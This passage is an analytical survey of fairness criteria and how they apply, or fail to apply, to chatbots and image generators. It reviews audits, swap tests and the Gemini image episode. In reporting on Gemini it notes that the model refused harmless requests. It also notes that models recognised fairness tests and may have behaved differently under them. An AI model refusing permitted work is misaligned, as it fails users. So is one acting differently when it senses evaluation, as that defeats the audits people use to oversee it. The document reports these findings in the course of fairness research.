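Verma and Rubin use "group fairness" to mean demographic parity, but most authors use it for the whole family of criteria that compare groups. Verma and Rubin also use "calibration" for what Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan call sufficiency, and "well-calibration" for the stricter requirement that scores match the true rates.

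"Disparate impact" has at least three meanings. In US law, it is a doctrine about practices with unequal effects. Pessach and Shmueli use the term for a ratio of selection rates, which does not account for merit. In Singh and Joachims' work on ranking, it is a constraint that accounts for merit by making clicks proportional to relevance. A ranking could satisfy this constraint and still give one group far more clicks.

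Authors who agree on a definition in words can still give different formulas for it. "Overall accuracy equality" should mean that the model is right equally often in each group. But the formula in *Fairness in Recommendation* adds the true positive rate to the true negative rate, which ignores how many people have each outcome. By this formula, Verma and Rubin's model scores 1.16 for men and 1.31 for women, a gap of 15 points, although its accuracy differs by only 3 points. The same survey separately lists "equalizing disincentives", which requires the true positive rate minus the false positive rate to be equal across groups. Since the true negative rate is 1 minus the false positive rate, the two formulas impose the same condition.

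The surveys also define treatment equality differently. Verma and Rubin divide the number of false negatives by the number of false positives, while *Fairness in Recommendation* compares the false negative and false positive rates. In the original loan example, the ratio of counts is 12/8, or 1.5, in group A and 6/14, or 0.43, in group B, so the lender fails under Verma and Rubin's definition. It passes under the other definition because both rates are 20% in both groups.

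*Fairness in Recommendation* gives the usual definition of individual fairness, that similar people should receive similar treatment. But it also describes the criterion as fairness among individuals within the same group, and suggests that men in the same age range could count as similar. On that reading, an employer could pay all its men one wage and all its women a lower wage for the same work, and still satisfy the criterion. Dwork and colleagues' condition covers every pair of people, so this employer would violate it if the metric treated equally qualified men and women as similar.

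Kusner and colleagues' original definition of counterfactual fairness requires only that a prediction stay the same if a person's sensitive attribute were different. Verma and Rubin's version is stricter and forbids predictions that depend on anything the attribute affects. A lender that subtracts $6,000 from the savings of everyone in group A, to remove the effect of family gifts, can meet the original definition. It fails the stricter version because it still uses savings, which depend on group.

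Surveys also contain mistakes. Verma and Rubin state that equal opportunity and demographic parity are equivalent if the groups have the same base rate. Suppose half of each group would repay a loan, and a lender approves 80% of repayers in both groups, but 10% of defaulters in group A and 30% in group B. The lender satisfies equal opportunity but not demographic parity, because it approves 45% of group A and 55% of group B. Anyone planning to use a criterion should therefore read the paper that introduced it and try the formula on a small table of counts.

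### Causes, assumptions and stages

Mehrabi and colleagues are best known for cataloguing sources of bias, and Pessach and Shmueli offer a shorter list of four:

- records that contain past prejudice or measurement errors
- missing data or unrepresentative samples
- training that minimises average error, which favours the majority
- proxies for sensitive attributes

A survey by Mitchell and colleagues (2021) looks at the choices people make before they apply any fairness criterion. According to *Machine learning fairness notions*, the survey examines how someone turns a social goal into a prediction problem by choosing the outcome, the population and the possible decisions. The hospital algorithm that predicted cost instead of illness went wrong at the choice of outcome.

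Hort and colleagues instead sort methods by the stage at which a developer applies them. They asked the researchers who wrote 309 papers to check the descriptions of their work, and added 32 papers as a result. They assign 123 of the final 341 papers to pre-processing, 212 to in-processing and 56 to post-processing. They report that 70 papers fall under more than one stage, but the three counts exceed the total by only 50, so at most 50 papers can. Some of the 70 may combine several methods within one stage.

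### The values behind a ranking

Zehlike and colleagues classify ranking methods partly by the assumptions behind each method about the world. They borrow two extreme positions from Friedler and colleagues: "what you see is what you get", the assumption that recorded features measure people's true qualities well, and "we are all equal", the assumption that differences between groups come from biased measurement.

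In 2015, for example, white students averaged 534 on the SAT mathematics section and Black students averaged 428. Someone who takes the first position would rank applicants by score, while someone who takes the second would treat the 106-point gap as measurement error and might rank each group separately. No dataset can settle which position is right, because nobody observes the true quality that the test is supposed to measure.

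The survey also uses philosophical ideas of equal opportunity. Formal equality of opportunity judges candidates only by relevant qualifications, whatever advantages helped them gain those qualifications. A stronger version also requires the test to be equally accurate for people from different backgrounds, and Zehlike and colleagues place equalized odds under this version. Substantive equality of opportunity concerns people's lifetime prospects, so it can justify correcting for unequal schooling.

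These labels help a university see what it is committing to, but they are hard to apply to real algorithms. FA\*IR and LinkedIn's method both guarantee a protected group a minimum number of places near the top. Zehlike and colleagues first group LinkedIn's method with those that lean towards "we are all equal", because its minimums ignore scores. They then classify it as leaning the other way, because it uses scores to choose between candidates when several would satisfy the minimums. Because the label can depend on such a detail, it is a weak basis for choosing between two algorithms.

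### Distinctions specific to recommendation

*Fairness in Recommendation* classifies work along nine dimensions. Several of them separate criteria that require different things of a system. For example, static criteria assume that an item's popularity is fixed, while dynamic ones allow for an unpopular song becoming a hit and no longer needing protection. "Personalized" fairness lets each user choose which attributes, such as age or sex, their recommendations should not depend on.

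Other dimensions have little to do with what counts as fair. One separates systems that store data centrally from those that leave it on users' devices, and another separates methods that explain unfairness from those that only reduce it. Two recommenders could differ on both dimensions and still satisfy the same criterion.

The groups also differ from those in classification. One experiment in the survey compares the most active 5% of shoppers with everyone else and finds that the active group gets much better recommendations. This matters commercially, but getting worse recommendations because you shop less often is not the same kind of disadvantage as being refused a loan because of race. Kamishima and colleagues made a stranger choice when they tested their method on sushi preferences, where one of their "sensitive" features was whether the sushi contained seafood.

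### What researchers tend to study

Hort and colleagues found fewer than 10 papers a year on fairness in classifiers from 2009 to 2016, then 20 in 2017 and 46 in 2018. In-processing accounts for 62% of their collection and post-processing for only 16%, even though post-processing did well in Cruz and Hardt's experiments.

Researchers often work with just two groups. Pessach and Shmueli's main table marks the sensitive attribute as binary for all four group measures it lists, although the formulas extend easily to more groups. This restriction is somewhat less common in ranking research, where six of the eight score-based methods that Zehlike and colleagues compare can handle more than two groups. Four of the eight also address people who belong to several disadvantaged groups at once, but none of the learning-to-rank methods in the survey do.

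Individual fairness gets less attention. In their February 2026 review, Benítez-Peña and colleagues searched for work that combines it with group fairness. Many papers mentioned both ideas in their introductions but did not combine them, and the review kept only 16 works. It also cites a 2025 survey by Bernard and Balog, which found individual fairness largely unexplored in information retrieval.

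This small field relies heavily on three datasets: Adult, COMPAS and German Credit. In the table by Benítez-Peña and colleagues, Adult and German Credit each appear in 9 of the 16 works and COMPAS in 8, and 13 works use at least one of the three. They write that each dataset appears in about 20% of the studies, but that figure seems to be its share of all 46 dataset uses.

Ranking researchers use a wider range of data. Zehlike and colleagues list 19 datasets, 15 of which appear in only one of the papers they surveyed. One ranks astronauts by hours in space and treats their college subject as the sensitive attribute. Another ranks flights and treats the airline as the sensitive attribute. Zehlike and colleagues complain that researchers rarely justify a dataset except by its availability. A test on astronaut data can show that an algorithm runs correctly, but it is little help in judging whether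 the algorithm would treat an employer's job applicants fairly.

### Choosing a criterion with a survey

*Machine learning fairness notions*, by Karima Makhlouf and colleagues, gives the most attention to choosing a criterion. Its decision diagram leads to a suitable one based on whether reliable outcome data exist, whether base rates differ, how serious each kind of error is and whether a law imposes a requirement. This is a sensible way to rule criteria out. For example, a lender with no trustworthy repayment records cannot rely on equalized odds.

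Users of the diagram still have to answer its questions themselves. Amsterdam's officials would have had to decide whether their doubtful labels counted as reliable outcomes, and how bad a needless investigation was compared with a missed error. A survey can list these questions, but the answers depend on the city's records and its residents' priorities.

The survey also limits its scope to single decisions that do not affect the outcome being predicted, but two of its examples fall outside that scope. In one, a tool predicts child maltreatment so that social workers can prevent it. In the other, a lender's high interest rates make borrowers more likely to default.

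Advice for a specific field can be more direct. *The Fairness of Credit Scoring Models* (2022) cites a comparison in which Kozodoi, Jacob and Lessmann recommend separation for credit scoring because it accounts for the different costs of errors. Separation does distinguish wrongful refusals from wrongful approvals, but it gives no weight to either. A lender can use its costs to choose among the error rates that both groups could reach, but those costs do not show whether the rates should be equal.

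Methods that combine criteria make the choice explicit but no easier. Many of the methods that Benítez-Peña and colleagues review add separately weighted penalties for group and individual unfairness to the training objective. Suppose two models are equally accurate, but the first has a group penalty of 10 and an individual penalty of 2, while the second has a group penalty of 4 and an individual penalty of 5. The second model has the lower weighted total unless the weight on individual unfairness is at least twice the weight on group unfairness. Benítez-Peña and colleagues found little guidance on how to set such weights in practice.

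## Why the criteria do not carry over unchanged to generated text and images

A lender can compare its approval rates because it knows who applied, which group each applicant belongs to and whom it approved. Fairness criteria for classification, ranking and recommendation make the same kind of assumptions:

- a defined population
- a known group for each case
- outputs that someone can count or compare
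- usually, a true outcome
- a known use of the output

Structured systems often meet these assumptions only roughly. A lender, for example, does not know whether the applicants it refused would have repaid, but that question has a correct answer. When a chatbot writes a letter, there may be no correct answer to compare it with.

### A request for a reference letter

*First-Person Fairness in Chatbots* (Eloundou, Beutel and colleagues, 2024) contrasts typical chatbot tasks, such as writing a résumé, with the decisions fairness research has traditionally studied, such as screening résumés. Suppose a manager asks a chatbot for a letter recommending Maria, a laboratory technician, for a master's program.

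Demographic parity compares selection rates, but the chatbot writes a letter for everyone who asks, so its selection rate is 100% for every group. An auditor could instead count the letters that contain a given word. Suppose "brilliant" appears in 20 of 100 letters about women and 30 of 100 about men, while "dependable" appears in 40 of the women's letters and 25 of the men's. Both counts violate parity, in opposite directions, and the auditor can't tell from either whose letters are stronger. *Quantifying Fairness in LLMs Beyond Tokens* (2025) argues more generally that group criteria are unsuitable for long answers because they rely on statistics of numerical outputs. The auditor also may not know which group each person belongs to, since a manager may give only a surname.

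Equalized odds requires a true outcome, and there is no correct letter to compare this one with. Checking whether Maria later completes the degree would test a prediction, but the manager asked the chatbot to make a case for her.

Calibration needs a score for the outcome being predicted, but a language model calculates probabilities for the next piece of text. If a model assigns a 70% chance to "hardworking" as the next word in a sentence about Maria, that number is not the probability that she is hardworking or that anything else about her is true.

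For individual fairness, the auditor must measure the distance between two letters as well as between two employees. "I recommend her without reservation" and "I recommend her with one reservation" have similar wording but very different effects, and two equally strong letters may not share a sentence. The right distance also depends on where the letter goes. One lukewarm remark could ruin a scholarship application but do no harm to an application for a summer job. Counterfactual fairness has a related problem. If Maria were a man, the letter should say "he", so someone has to decide which differences between the two versions matter.

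Exposure criteria do not apply here. The chatbot may have learned to write references from thousands of websites, but it shows the manager none of them, so there are no ranking positions to divide among the sites.

*Toward Valid Measurement Of (Un)fairness For Generative AI* (Truong, Zimmermann and Heidari, 2025) identifies a difficulty behind several of these failures: it is unclear how generated content benefits or harms anyone. A loan approval is valuable in itself, whereas a reference letter helps Maria only if its reader responds well to it.

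### The impossibility argument

*The Impossibility of Fair LLMs* (Anthis, Lum and colleagues, 2024, revised 2025) argues from difficulties like these that fairness in general-purpose language models is intractable even by a single non-trivial criterion. This is a stronger claim than that of the theorems about base rates, which show that certain criteria conflict with one another.

They start with unawareness. Text contains sensitive attributes throughout, so a developer cannot simply leave them out. In their example, a sentence explains that Alice found a trip to South America easy because she grew up in Portugal. Deleting "Portugal" makes the sentence ungrammatical, and replacing it with "a country" removes its point. In Spanish and German, nouns have gender. Language models can also guess people's personal characteristics from their Reddit profiles.

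All this is true, but it rules out only unawareness, the weakest of the criteria. Unawareness already fails on tabular data because other features can act as proxies for the sensitive attribute, and most of the other criteria need that attribute anyway.

### Providers with no exposure to share

Someone who asks a chatbot for coffee shops in San Francisco still gets a list of businesses, and Anthis and colleagues accept that exposure criteria can apply to it. But someone who asks how coffee beans are roasted gets an explanation. If the chatbot compiles that explanation from five websites and names none of them, all five get zero exposure, which satisfies a criterion of equal exposure without protecting the providers it was meant to protect.

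This happens only if the answer leaves out its sources. If the chatbot links to the five websites, an auditor can count clicks again. Without links, it makes more sense to ask what the developer owes the websites than how to divide exposure fairly among them. Anthis and colleagues suggest treating the developer as another stakeholder, one that takes value from the providers. The developer could compensate them through a licence fee, but not through a rule for sharing exposure.

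### Every population and every use

In *Impossibility results for fair representations*, Lechner, Ben-David and colleagues (2021) support the argument with a proof that any rule approving some possible applicants and refusing others will badly violate demographic parity in some population.

The proof starts from the fact that any such rule must approve someone in one group and refuse someone in the other. If every applicant at a bank branch is like the person from their own group, the branch approves 100% of one group and 0% of the other. For example, a lender that requires an income of $40,000 may satisfy parity at a branch where half of each group earns that much, but it will fail completely at a branch where everyone in group A does and no one in group B does.

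Lechner and colleagues prove a similar result for equalized odds, except for classifiers that make no mistakes. They conclude that no way of processing data in advance can guarantee fair decisions in every later use.

Anthis and colleagues apply this to language models, which people use in every country and for many kinds of tasks. They add that different tasks call for different treatment of the same attribute. A lender should ignore a person's sex, but a doctor or someone editing an email about a dispute at work may need to know it. Removing all information about sex from a model might protect loan applicants, but it would make the model's medical advice worse.

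The theorem is weaker support than it first appears. It concerns yes-or-no classifiers, so it applies to an ordinary credit model as much as to a chatbot, and nobody concludes from it that fair lending is impossible. It rules out a guarantee of parity for every conceivable population, but a lender needs parity only among the people who apply. Lechner and colleagues accept that this is achievable when the population is known in advance.

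The main difference is that the developer of a general-purpose model cannot list all the ways people will use it, whereas a lender can find out who its applicants are. Anthis and colleagues also think it is infeasible with current methods to make a model disregard an attribute in one task and use it properly in the next, though better methods could change that.

### Fair parts and unfair wholes

The remaining premise is that a system built from fair parts may be unfair. *Fairness Under Composition* (Dwork and Ilvento, 2018) illustrates this with online advertising.

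Suppose 100 women and 100 men are equally qualified for a job, and an employer bids to show its advertisement to a random 60% of each group. A household-goods firm, which always bids more than the employer, bids for 50 of the women and 20 of the men because women in this market buy more of its products. Each person sees at most one advertisement, so the job advertisement reaches 60% of the remaining 50 women and 60% of the remaining 80 men, which is 30 women and 48 men. The employer treated both groups alike, and the firm had a commercial reason for its choices, but equally qualified women are much less likely to see the job advertisement.

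The employer could bid more for women until its job advertisements reach equal numbers of women and men. But if the household-goods firm bids most for new mothers, the extra job advertisements will all go to other women. There would then be parity by sex, but new mothers would still see none of the job advertisements.

Dwork and Ilvento propose a better remedy, in which the website first tosses a coin for each person to decide which firm may bid. The job advertisement then reaches an average of 30 women and 30 men, but the website shows only about 95 advertisements instead of 148.

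Repeated decisions can also violate a fairness criterion that each decision meets on its own. Suppose everyone in group B has a 75% chance of admission at each of two colleges, while half of group A has a 50% chance at each and the other half is certain to get in. Each college admits 75% of both groups on average, but the share who get at least one offer is 93.75% in group B and 87.5% in group A. Dwork and Ilvento regard this violation as partly a technicality, because the chances of the weakest and strongest applicants are closer together after two attempts than after one.

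Many generative systems also combine several models. A chatbot may rewrite a user's request and pass it to a separate image model, and testing each model alone would not show how the pair behaves. Dwork and Ilvento prove that a system built from fair parts can be unfair, not that it always is. They also show how to build a fair system from parts that seem unfair. The sensible response is to test the finished product, which is often easier for an outside auditor of a chatbot than testing its parts.

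Anthis and colleagues also see some promise in composition. For example, a developer could use one model to check another's output for unfairness in a particular context, although the checking model may miss the same problems.

### Language models with a fixed task

"Impossibility" is a strong word for this argument. Anthis and colleagues state that they did not develop their claims mathematically, and they acknowledge that new criteria designed for general-purpose systems might avoid the problems. Their premises show that nobody can certify a general-purpose model as fair for every purpose, but not that a model must be unfair for any particular purpose.

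If an employer uses a language model only to sort applications into "interview" and "reject", all five assumptions can hold again. The population is the people who applied, the employer can ask for their sex and age, and each output is one of two words. The employer may also learn how well the people it hired performed. It can then calculate selection rates and precision as it would for any classifier. It can also adjust the results afterwards. *Group Fairness Meets the Black Box* (2025) extends this post-processing to closed language models, which outsiders can use but not retrain. Maria's university could therefore use the ordinary criteria to audit a model that *reads* reference letters, even though they cannot be applied to her manager's chatbot.

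Anthis and colleagues accept that language models can do conventional tasks, but point out that this is not the models' main use. They also object that a model trained on a vast body of text has no identifiable target population, even when someone uses it to predict reoffending. This objection is weak because an auditor can compare the decisions made about real defendants without knowing whose writing the model learned from.

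A mathematical limit exists for some generative tasks. One of Than's theorems covers any system whose failures can be measured with a non-negative number. Suppose the best possible translation system averages three errors a page in one language and one in another. A system with equal error rates must then average at least three errors a page in both, which makes translations in the second language worse without improving those in the first. But the theorem applies only after someone has defined an error, which is feasible for translation and much harder for a reference letter.

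### New general criteria

Truong and colleagues offer a criterion broad enough to cover generated text. They adapt a principle called fair equality of chances, which separates morally arbitrary factors, such as race, from morally decisive ones, such as need or merit. If s and s′ are two values of the arbitrary factors and d is a value of the decisive ones, the distribution F of benefits and harms must satisfy

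F(· | s, d) = F(· | s′, d).

When the benefit is a loan, the formula gives demographic parity if nothing counts as decisive, and equalized odds if the decisive factor is whether the applicant would repay. For Maria's letter, the benefit might be how strong admissions staff find it, and the decisive factor might be her record at work. The formula shows what an auditor has to specify, but Truong and colleagues acknowledge that it does not settle disagreements about those choices.

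*Causally Fair Generation with Large Language Models* (2026) starts from causal criteria instead. It defines the task of fair generation, in which a system removes selected sources of disparity from its output and keeps those that someone has judged permissible. Maria's sex could then affect the pronouns in her letter but not the amount of praise. This avoids the absurd requirement that letters be identical, but someone must again decide which causal routes are permissible.

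### Evaluation in a specific context

Anthis and colleagues still want researchers to measure fairness. They mainly propose evaluating a model in a particular context, with real users and identifiable harms. They doubt that "trick tests", such as checking which person a model matches to a pronoun, can provide good evidence that a model is fair or unfair.

An evaluation of generated reference letters might begin with actual requests from managers. The auditor could generate letters from the same facts under women's and men's names, then ask admissions staff which candidates they would prefer. This design provides a population of requests, groups defined by the names, choices that can be counted, and a known use for the letters. It does not provide a true outcome, but the auditor can compare how often staff prefer women and men without one.

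But each such study covers only one use. Studying twenty uses in fifty countries, with ten pairs of groups to compare for each use in each country, would require 10,000 comparisons. Anthis and colleagues therefore want developers to share data on how people use their models, and they suggest using AI to run more of the evaluations. They warn that these AI evaluators would have their own biases.

In *Position*, a paper on evaluating generative models, Vladimirova, Franceschi and Issenhuth (2026) respond to the view that fairness depends on local context. They argue that this makes standard reporting more important, because people still need to compare how a system behaves in different contexts. When they tested one model, the rate of stereotyped wording for the worst-affected group ranged from 4% to 23%, depending on the kind of prompt. An auditor with a 5% limit could therefore pass or fail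 the same model by choosing different prompts.

Vladimirova and colleagues propose a "Fairness Card", on which anyone making a claim about a system's fairness would state the prompts, groups, settings and scoring method behind it. They admit that a developer could still pick flattering prompts, and that a card cannot settle which harms matter, but readers would at least see which prompts were chosen. Real usage data would help more, because auditors could sample from a population, as a lender does, instead of relying on invented prompts.

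The two proposals are compatible. To check whether a chatbot gives men and women equally good advice, a hospital needs a test built around its own patients. It also needs to know how the developer tested the model before it can trust the developer's figures.

### Stereotypes, insults and erasure

Even a perfect measure of who benefits from generated text would miss some of the harm. Suppose a chatbot consistently praises women for their warmth and men for their intellect. Universities might still admit both at the same rate, but thousands of readers would have seen the same stereotype. Researchers call this representational harm, because it affects how people see a group. They distinguish it from allocative harm, which affects who gets a resource such as a loan or a job.

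*From Fair Representation to Just Recognition in Generative AI* (Engelmann and Susser, 2026) explains that the fairness literature has concentrated on allocation because, in the past, most high-stakes systems made predictions to inform decisions, and because quantities of loans or jobs are easier to formalise than the meaning of a picture. A credit model also describes people, but only as likely or unlikely to repay. A generative model can describe any group in any context, including by playing the part of one of its members.

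Some representational harm shows up only across many outputs. For example, researchers have found image searches that associate women with words such as "smiling" and men with words such as "engineers". Demographic parity is fairly easy to adapt to such cases, because an auditor can count how often each word appears with each group.

A single output can also be demeaning on its own, such as when a system labels a photograph of a person with the name of an animal. Comparing rates across groups can miss this harm, because a system that insults 2% of people in every group satisfies demographic parity exactly. Even equal rates of the same insult need not mean equal harm. Wang, Phan and colleagues (2025) suggest in *Fairness through Difference Awareness* that the word "terrorist" may hurt a Muslim more than it hurts a girl.

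Erasure is even harder to count. A system may leave a group out or give it the customs of a more dominant group. If a chatbot describes every "traditional wedding" as a church service, an audit of how it portrays Hindu weddings will have nothing to examine. Image labels that allow only "man" and "woman" erase people who are neither, and an auditor who uses the same labels will not notice. Tone and framing can also be unfair when no single word is objectionable, and *Bias Ahead* (2026) argues that standard fairness metrics do not capture this.

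Engelmann and Susser think accuracy is the wrong goal for portrayals of social groups. They cite Safiya Noble's finding that image searches for "doctors" returned mostly men and searches for "nurses" mostly women. These results roughly matched the American workforce at the time, but they arguably reinforced the idea that women belong in the lower-status job. Accuracy also requires someone to decide what a group is really like. Members of a religion may disagree about its customs, and a developer who averages their answers may produce a portrait that few of them recognise.

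Engelmann and Susser would instead ask whether a portrayal undermines people's ability to take part in society as equals, a standard they take from the political philosopher Nancy Fraser. This explains why a true picture can do harm and why some false ones are harmless. But the standard is much harder to apply than accuracy, and Engelmann and Susser accept that no metric can calculate it and that the public has to settle it through debate. A developer releasing an image model next month cannot wait for that debate to end, but can still use inaccuracy as a warning sign, as Engelmann and Susser agree.

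### Google's Gemini images

Google ran into this problem in February 2024, three weeks after it added image generation to its Gemini chatbot. Users had generated pictures of Black Nazi soldiers and Black Vikings, and the system apparently refused to depict white people, according to Gizmodo (2024). Critics including Elon Musk called the company "woke", and Google paused the feature (Morris, *Google halts Gemini AI image tool weeks after launch as complaints surge*, 22 February 2024).

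The next day, Raghavan (2024), a Google senior vice president, gave the company's explanation in *Gemini image generation got it wrong. We'll do better*. He wrote that Google had tuned the system to show a range of people, since someone who asks for football players probably does not want to see only one ethnicity, but the tuning did not account for requests where a range was clearly wrong. The model had also become far more cautious than Google intended and refused some harmless requests.

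Showing a range of people and showing history accurately can require very different images. The table gives the number of women each goal implies in 100 single-person images.

| Request | Equal representation | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| A doctor, in a country where 30% of doctors are women | 50 | 30 |
| A member of a parliament that excluded women | 50 | 0 |
| A female astronaut | 50 | 100 |

Nobody would want equal representation for the parliament or the astronaut. For the doctor, either figure is defensible, and so is the share of women among doctors in the user's own country. Anthis and colleagues describe the same open question about search results for "CEO". Google's stated aim was to show a range of people for general requests and to be accurate about specific people and historical settings. That rule is sensible, but it leaves open how wide the range should be.

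The two targets also apply to different things. Equal representation is a property of many pictures taken together, so a single picture of a doctor cannot violate it, but a single picture of a Black Nazi soldier can mislead someone about history. An auditor who only counted the people in Gemini's images might have rated it well for diversity and missed the historical error.

Wang and colleagues call the missing ability "difference awareness", meaning that a model recognises when it should treat groups differently. Their examples include US conscription law, which applies only to men. They separate factual questions like this from questions of value, and they found that existing methods for reducing bias may make models do worse on this measure. *Do LLMs Really Lack Difference Awareness?* (2026) tests only the value questions, because a model can get a factual question wrong simply by not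 knowing the fact. By Google's account, Gemini failed mainly because the company had applied a rule about diversity to requests where it did not fit, rather than because the model lacked knowledge.

The refusals are easier to audit. A system either produces a picture or does not, so an auditor can request "a white teacher" and "a Black teacher" many times each and compare the refusal rates, as one would compare a lender's rejection rates for two groups. Vladimirova and colleagues criticize many audits for discarding refusals as missing data. An audit of Gemini that did so would have missed one of the two faults Google admitted.

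## What is measured in generative systems instead

Most fairness tests for language models keep a request the same, change who it concerns and compare the outputs. Others count how often each group appears, or ask questions with an answer key. *Fairness Definitions in Language Models Explained* (Doan, Chu and colleagues, 2024) sorts the definitions by type of model. For medium-sized models that developers retrain for each task, it separates intrinsic bias, in the model's internal representations and word probabilities, from extrinsic bias, in its performance on a task. For large models it lists four approaches, all based on outputs. The table adds the older criterion that each most resembles.

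| Approach | What the evaluator compares | Nearest older criterion |
|---|---|---|
| Demographic representation | How often each group appears | Demographic parity, or a target share |
| Stereotypical association | How often a word or job appears with each group | Independence |
| Counterfactual fairness | Outputs for the same prompt with another name or identity | Counterfactual fairness, in a weaker form |
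| Performance disparities | Accuracy for each group | Equal accuracy or separation |

None of the four is derived from calibration or from the exposure criteria for ranking. Doan and colleagues separate the models by size because outsiders usually cannot examine the internals of the largest ones. But access matters more than size, since researchers can measure intrinsic bias in any model whose weights they can download.

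### Swapping names on résumés

The best-known swap test copies field experiments in which researchers sent employers identical applications under different names. Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026), in *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, gave 14 models 24,024 pairs of applications for real entry-level jobs. The profiles in each pair had the same education, work history, age and sex, but one had a distinctively Black name and the other a distinctively White one. The model answered "yes" or "no" to offering a phone interview.

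GPT-3.5, released in 2023, accepted only the White-named applicant in 953 pairs and only the Black-named applicant in 443, a gap in selection rates of 2.1 percentage points. Of the 13 newer models, nine favoured Black names, by 0.4 to 3.0 percentage points, and four, including GPT-5.4-mini from March 2026, showed no clear gap in either direction. GPT-3.5 also favoured men, while most of the newer models favoured women. Gao and colleagues suggest that changes in training reversed the bias, but they did not test this, and only one of their models dates from 2023.

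This is conditional demographic parity, with the whole résumé as the legitimate factor. Like other group criteria, it can hide what happens to individuals. Llama-3.1-8B gave the two applicants different answers in 3,643 pairs (15%), but its gap was only 3.0 points because most of the differences cancelled out. Some of these differences may have come from the particular names rather than from race, and swapping one White name for another would show how many.

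In *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, Vohra and Ravikiran (2026) found even smaller gaps in five newer models, including GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5. They varied the names on job applications, loan applications and emergency patients' records. The models rated each case from 1 to 5, made a yes-or-no decision about it, or ranked four cases. None of the 36 planned comparisons between groups was statistically significant after correction for the number of tests. In hiring, selection rates for Black and White names differed by 0.2 percentage points, which could easily be due to chance.

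The result is strongest for ratings and for hiring rankings, where the study ruled out gaps as large as those in an earlier study of charitable aid. It could not rule out a ranking penalty of that size in lending or medicine, and it used only 12 basic profiles in each field.

When the models ranked four copies of one application under different names, they always declared a tie. They also tied copies that differed only in a detail such as a hobby, so the ties are not evidence that they handled race differently from other details. When asked what such a request was for, they called it a fairness or bias test 89% of the time, but only 2% of the time when the candidates also differed in quality. In the tests where quality differed, being listed first improved a candidate's rank by 0.11 places, an effect at least as large as any measured for race or sex. An audit that uses obvious copies may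 therefore show only how a model behaves when the request looks like a test.

Swap tests can also mislead when the names being compared are attached to applications of unequal strength. When Vohra and Ravikiran reworded their instructions for some of the applications, Black candidates appeared to do much worse because the Black names in this part of the test were assigned to weaker applications. When the researchers compared the same applications, the gap shrank from 0.32 to 0.01.

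### Why a swap is weaker than counterfactual fairness

A name swap changes only the name, not the other things that depend on a person's group. Suppose a woman's résumé has a two-year gap because she looked after her children, and she would have kept working if she had been a man. A model that penalises gaps will give the résumé the same low score under "Emily" and "Ryan", so it passes the swap test. It still fails counterfactual fairness, because she would have scored higher as a man.

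*Before a Human Reads the Name* (Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues, 2026) changed more of the record. It used 12 versions of each of 2,484 résumés, one for each combination of two sexes and six ethnic groups. The versions differed in names, titles, pronouns, affiliations and descriptions of the candidate, so a woman might be "understanding" and a man "technical". Five models, some of them several years old, then estimated a salary in the role of either an ordinary recruiter or a senior one. The average estimate was 1.0% to 2.8% higher for men, with every model and in both roles.

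A smaller test used the same descriptions in both versions and changed only the name, title and pronouns. The man's version still received a higher estimate in four of eight cases. In those four, the name, title and pronouns accounted for about a third to three-fifths of the gap, and the descriptions accounted for the rest. Changing the descriptions as well brings the test closer to counterfactual fairness if people describe women and men differently. But a language model generated the descriptive words and no human raters checked them, so the size of the gap partly reflects the researchers' choice of words.

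A small gap can also mean that the model did not detect the signal of group membership. Keita and colleagues asked four models to identify the candidates' groups. The models identified the intended group for almost all of the Arab, Asian, Black and Hispanic versions, but for only 48% of the Native American versions and 8% of the White ones. In the remaining cases, they usually answered that they could not tell.

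Testing only the final decision can also miss a problem. *Bias in the Tails* (Nghiem, Nguyen-Le et al., 2026) analysed nearly one million résumé summaries written by four models. The facts in the summaries hardly changed with the candidate's name, but the evaluative language sometimes did, mostly in extreme cases. In a simulated hiring process, this made outcomes less stable in both directions and did not consistently harm one group. An audit of selection rates could miss this because the gains and losses cancel out.

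### Earlier tests of decisions and recommendations

In 2023 Tamkin and colleagues published DiscrimEval, a swap test that compares, across demographic groups, the probability that a model answers "yes" to questions such as whether someone should get a loan. Eloundou and colleagues summarise its result as an advantage of roughly 34% for women, but that figure refers to odds, not probabilities. If a man has a 50% chance of a "yes", 34% higher odds give a woman a chance of about 57%. If he has a 90% chance, hers is about 92%.

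*Is ChatGPT Fair for Recommendation?* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2023) adapted the swap to lists. Its test, FaiRLLM, prompts the model for 20 songs or films for a fan of a particular singer or director, then repeats the request with an identity added, such as "a female fan". For each identity, the test measures the new list's overlap with the neutral one as the number of shared titles divided by the number of distinct titles across both lists. The unfairness score is the difference between the highest and lowest overlap among the groups.

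For films, the largest gaps were by country and race. The average overlap with the neutral lists was 0.49 for the racial group with the most similar lists and 0.33 for the group with the least similar, or roughly 13 and 10 shared films out of 20. Adding an age also changed about six of the 20 films, but the number was nearly the same for every age. Much of the change therefore comes from adding any description at all, which is a good reason to compare identities with each other.

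However, two lists can be equally similar to the neutral list and have nothing in common with each other. Suppose women get the first ten neutral songs plus ten new ones, and men get the last ten neutral songs plus ten other new ones. Both overlaps with the neutral list are 10/30, so the unfairness score is zero, although the women's and men's lists share no songs.

FaiRLLM also does not measure whether users like the recommendations. A user who mentions being Brazilian may want more Brazilian films, and would then be better served by a list that differs from the neutral one. The tests show that stating an identity changed ChatGPT's lists in 2023, but not that it made them worse. Testing that would require users' own ratings, which the older measures of fairness to users relied on.

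### Using a model as the judge

Long replies are harder to compare than a "yes" or a list of songs, because someone has to decide which differences matter. Eloundou and colleagues at OpenAI took the opening messages of 1.1 million real ChatGPT conversations and generated new replies as if the user had a typically female or typically male name. They then used GPT-4o to judge, from each request and a pair of replies, whether giving one reply to a woman and the other to a man would be a harmful stereotype.

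At first the researchers told GPT-4o which reply had gone to whom. It rated almost any difference as harmful, and often still did when they switched the labels. Hiding the labels reduced this problem.

The study's measure also has to allow for chance, since a chatbot can give the same person different replies. Suppose users ask for "ECE" projects, which could mean early childhood education or electrical and computer engineering. If 60% of women and 40% of men get education projects, a random pair of replies, one to a woman and one to a man, fits the stereotype 36% of the time (0.6 × 0.6) and reverses it 16% of the time (0.4 × 0.4). The measure is the difference, 20 percentage points. With two kinds of reply, this equals the gap between 60% and 40%, which is the gap used for demographic parity.

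For gender, this net rate was below 0.1% in a random sample of chats for all six models. It was highest for open-ended tasks such as writing stories, where it exceeded 2% for GPT-3.5 and stayed below 1% for the others. The quality of the replies did not differ significantly by gender or race. The final stage of training seems to have lowered the rate, since four models had rates 3 to 12 times as high before it.

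These low rates are only as reliable as the judge. The researchers compared its ratings of small samples of public chats with the average ratings of workers they recruited online.

| Comparison | Correlation with human ratings | Agreement on direction |
|---|---|---|
| Women and men | 0.86 | 90% |
| Asian and White | 0.75 | 68% |
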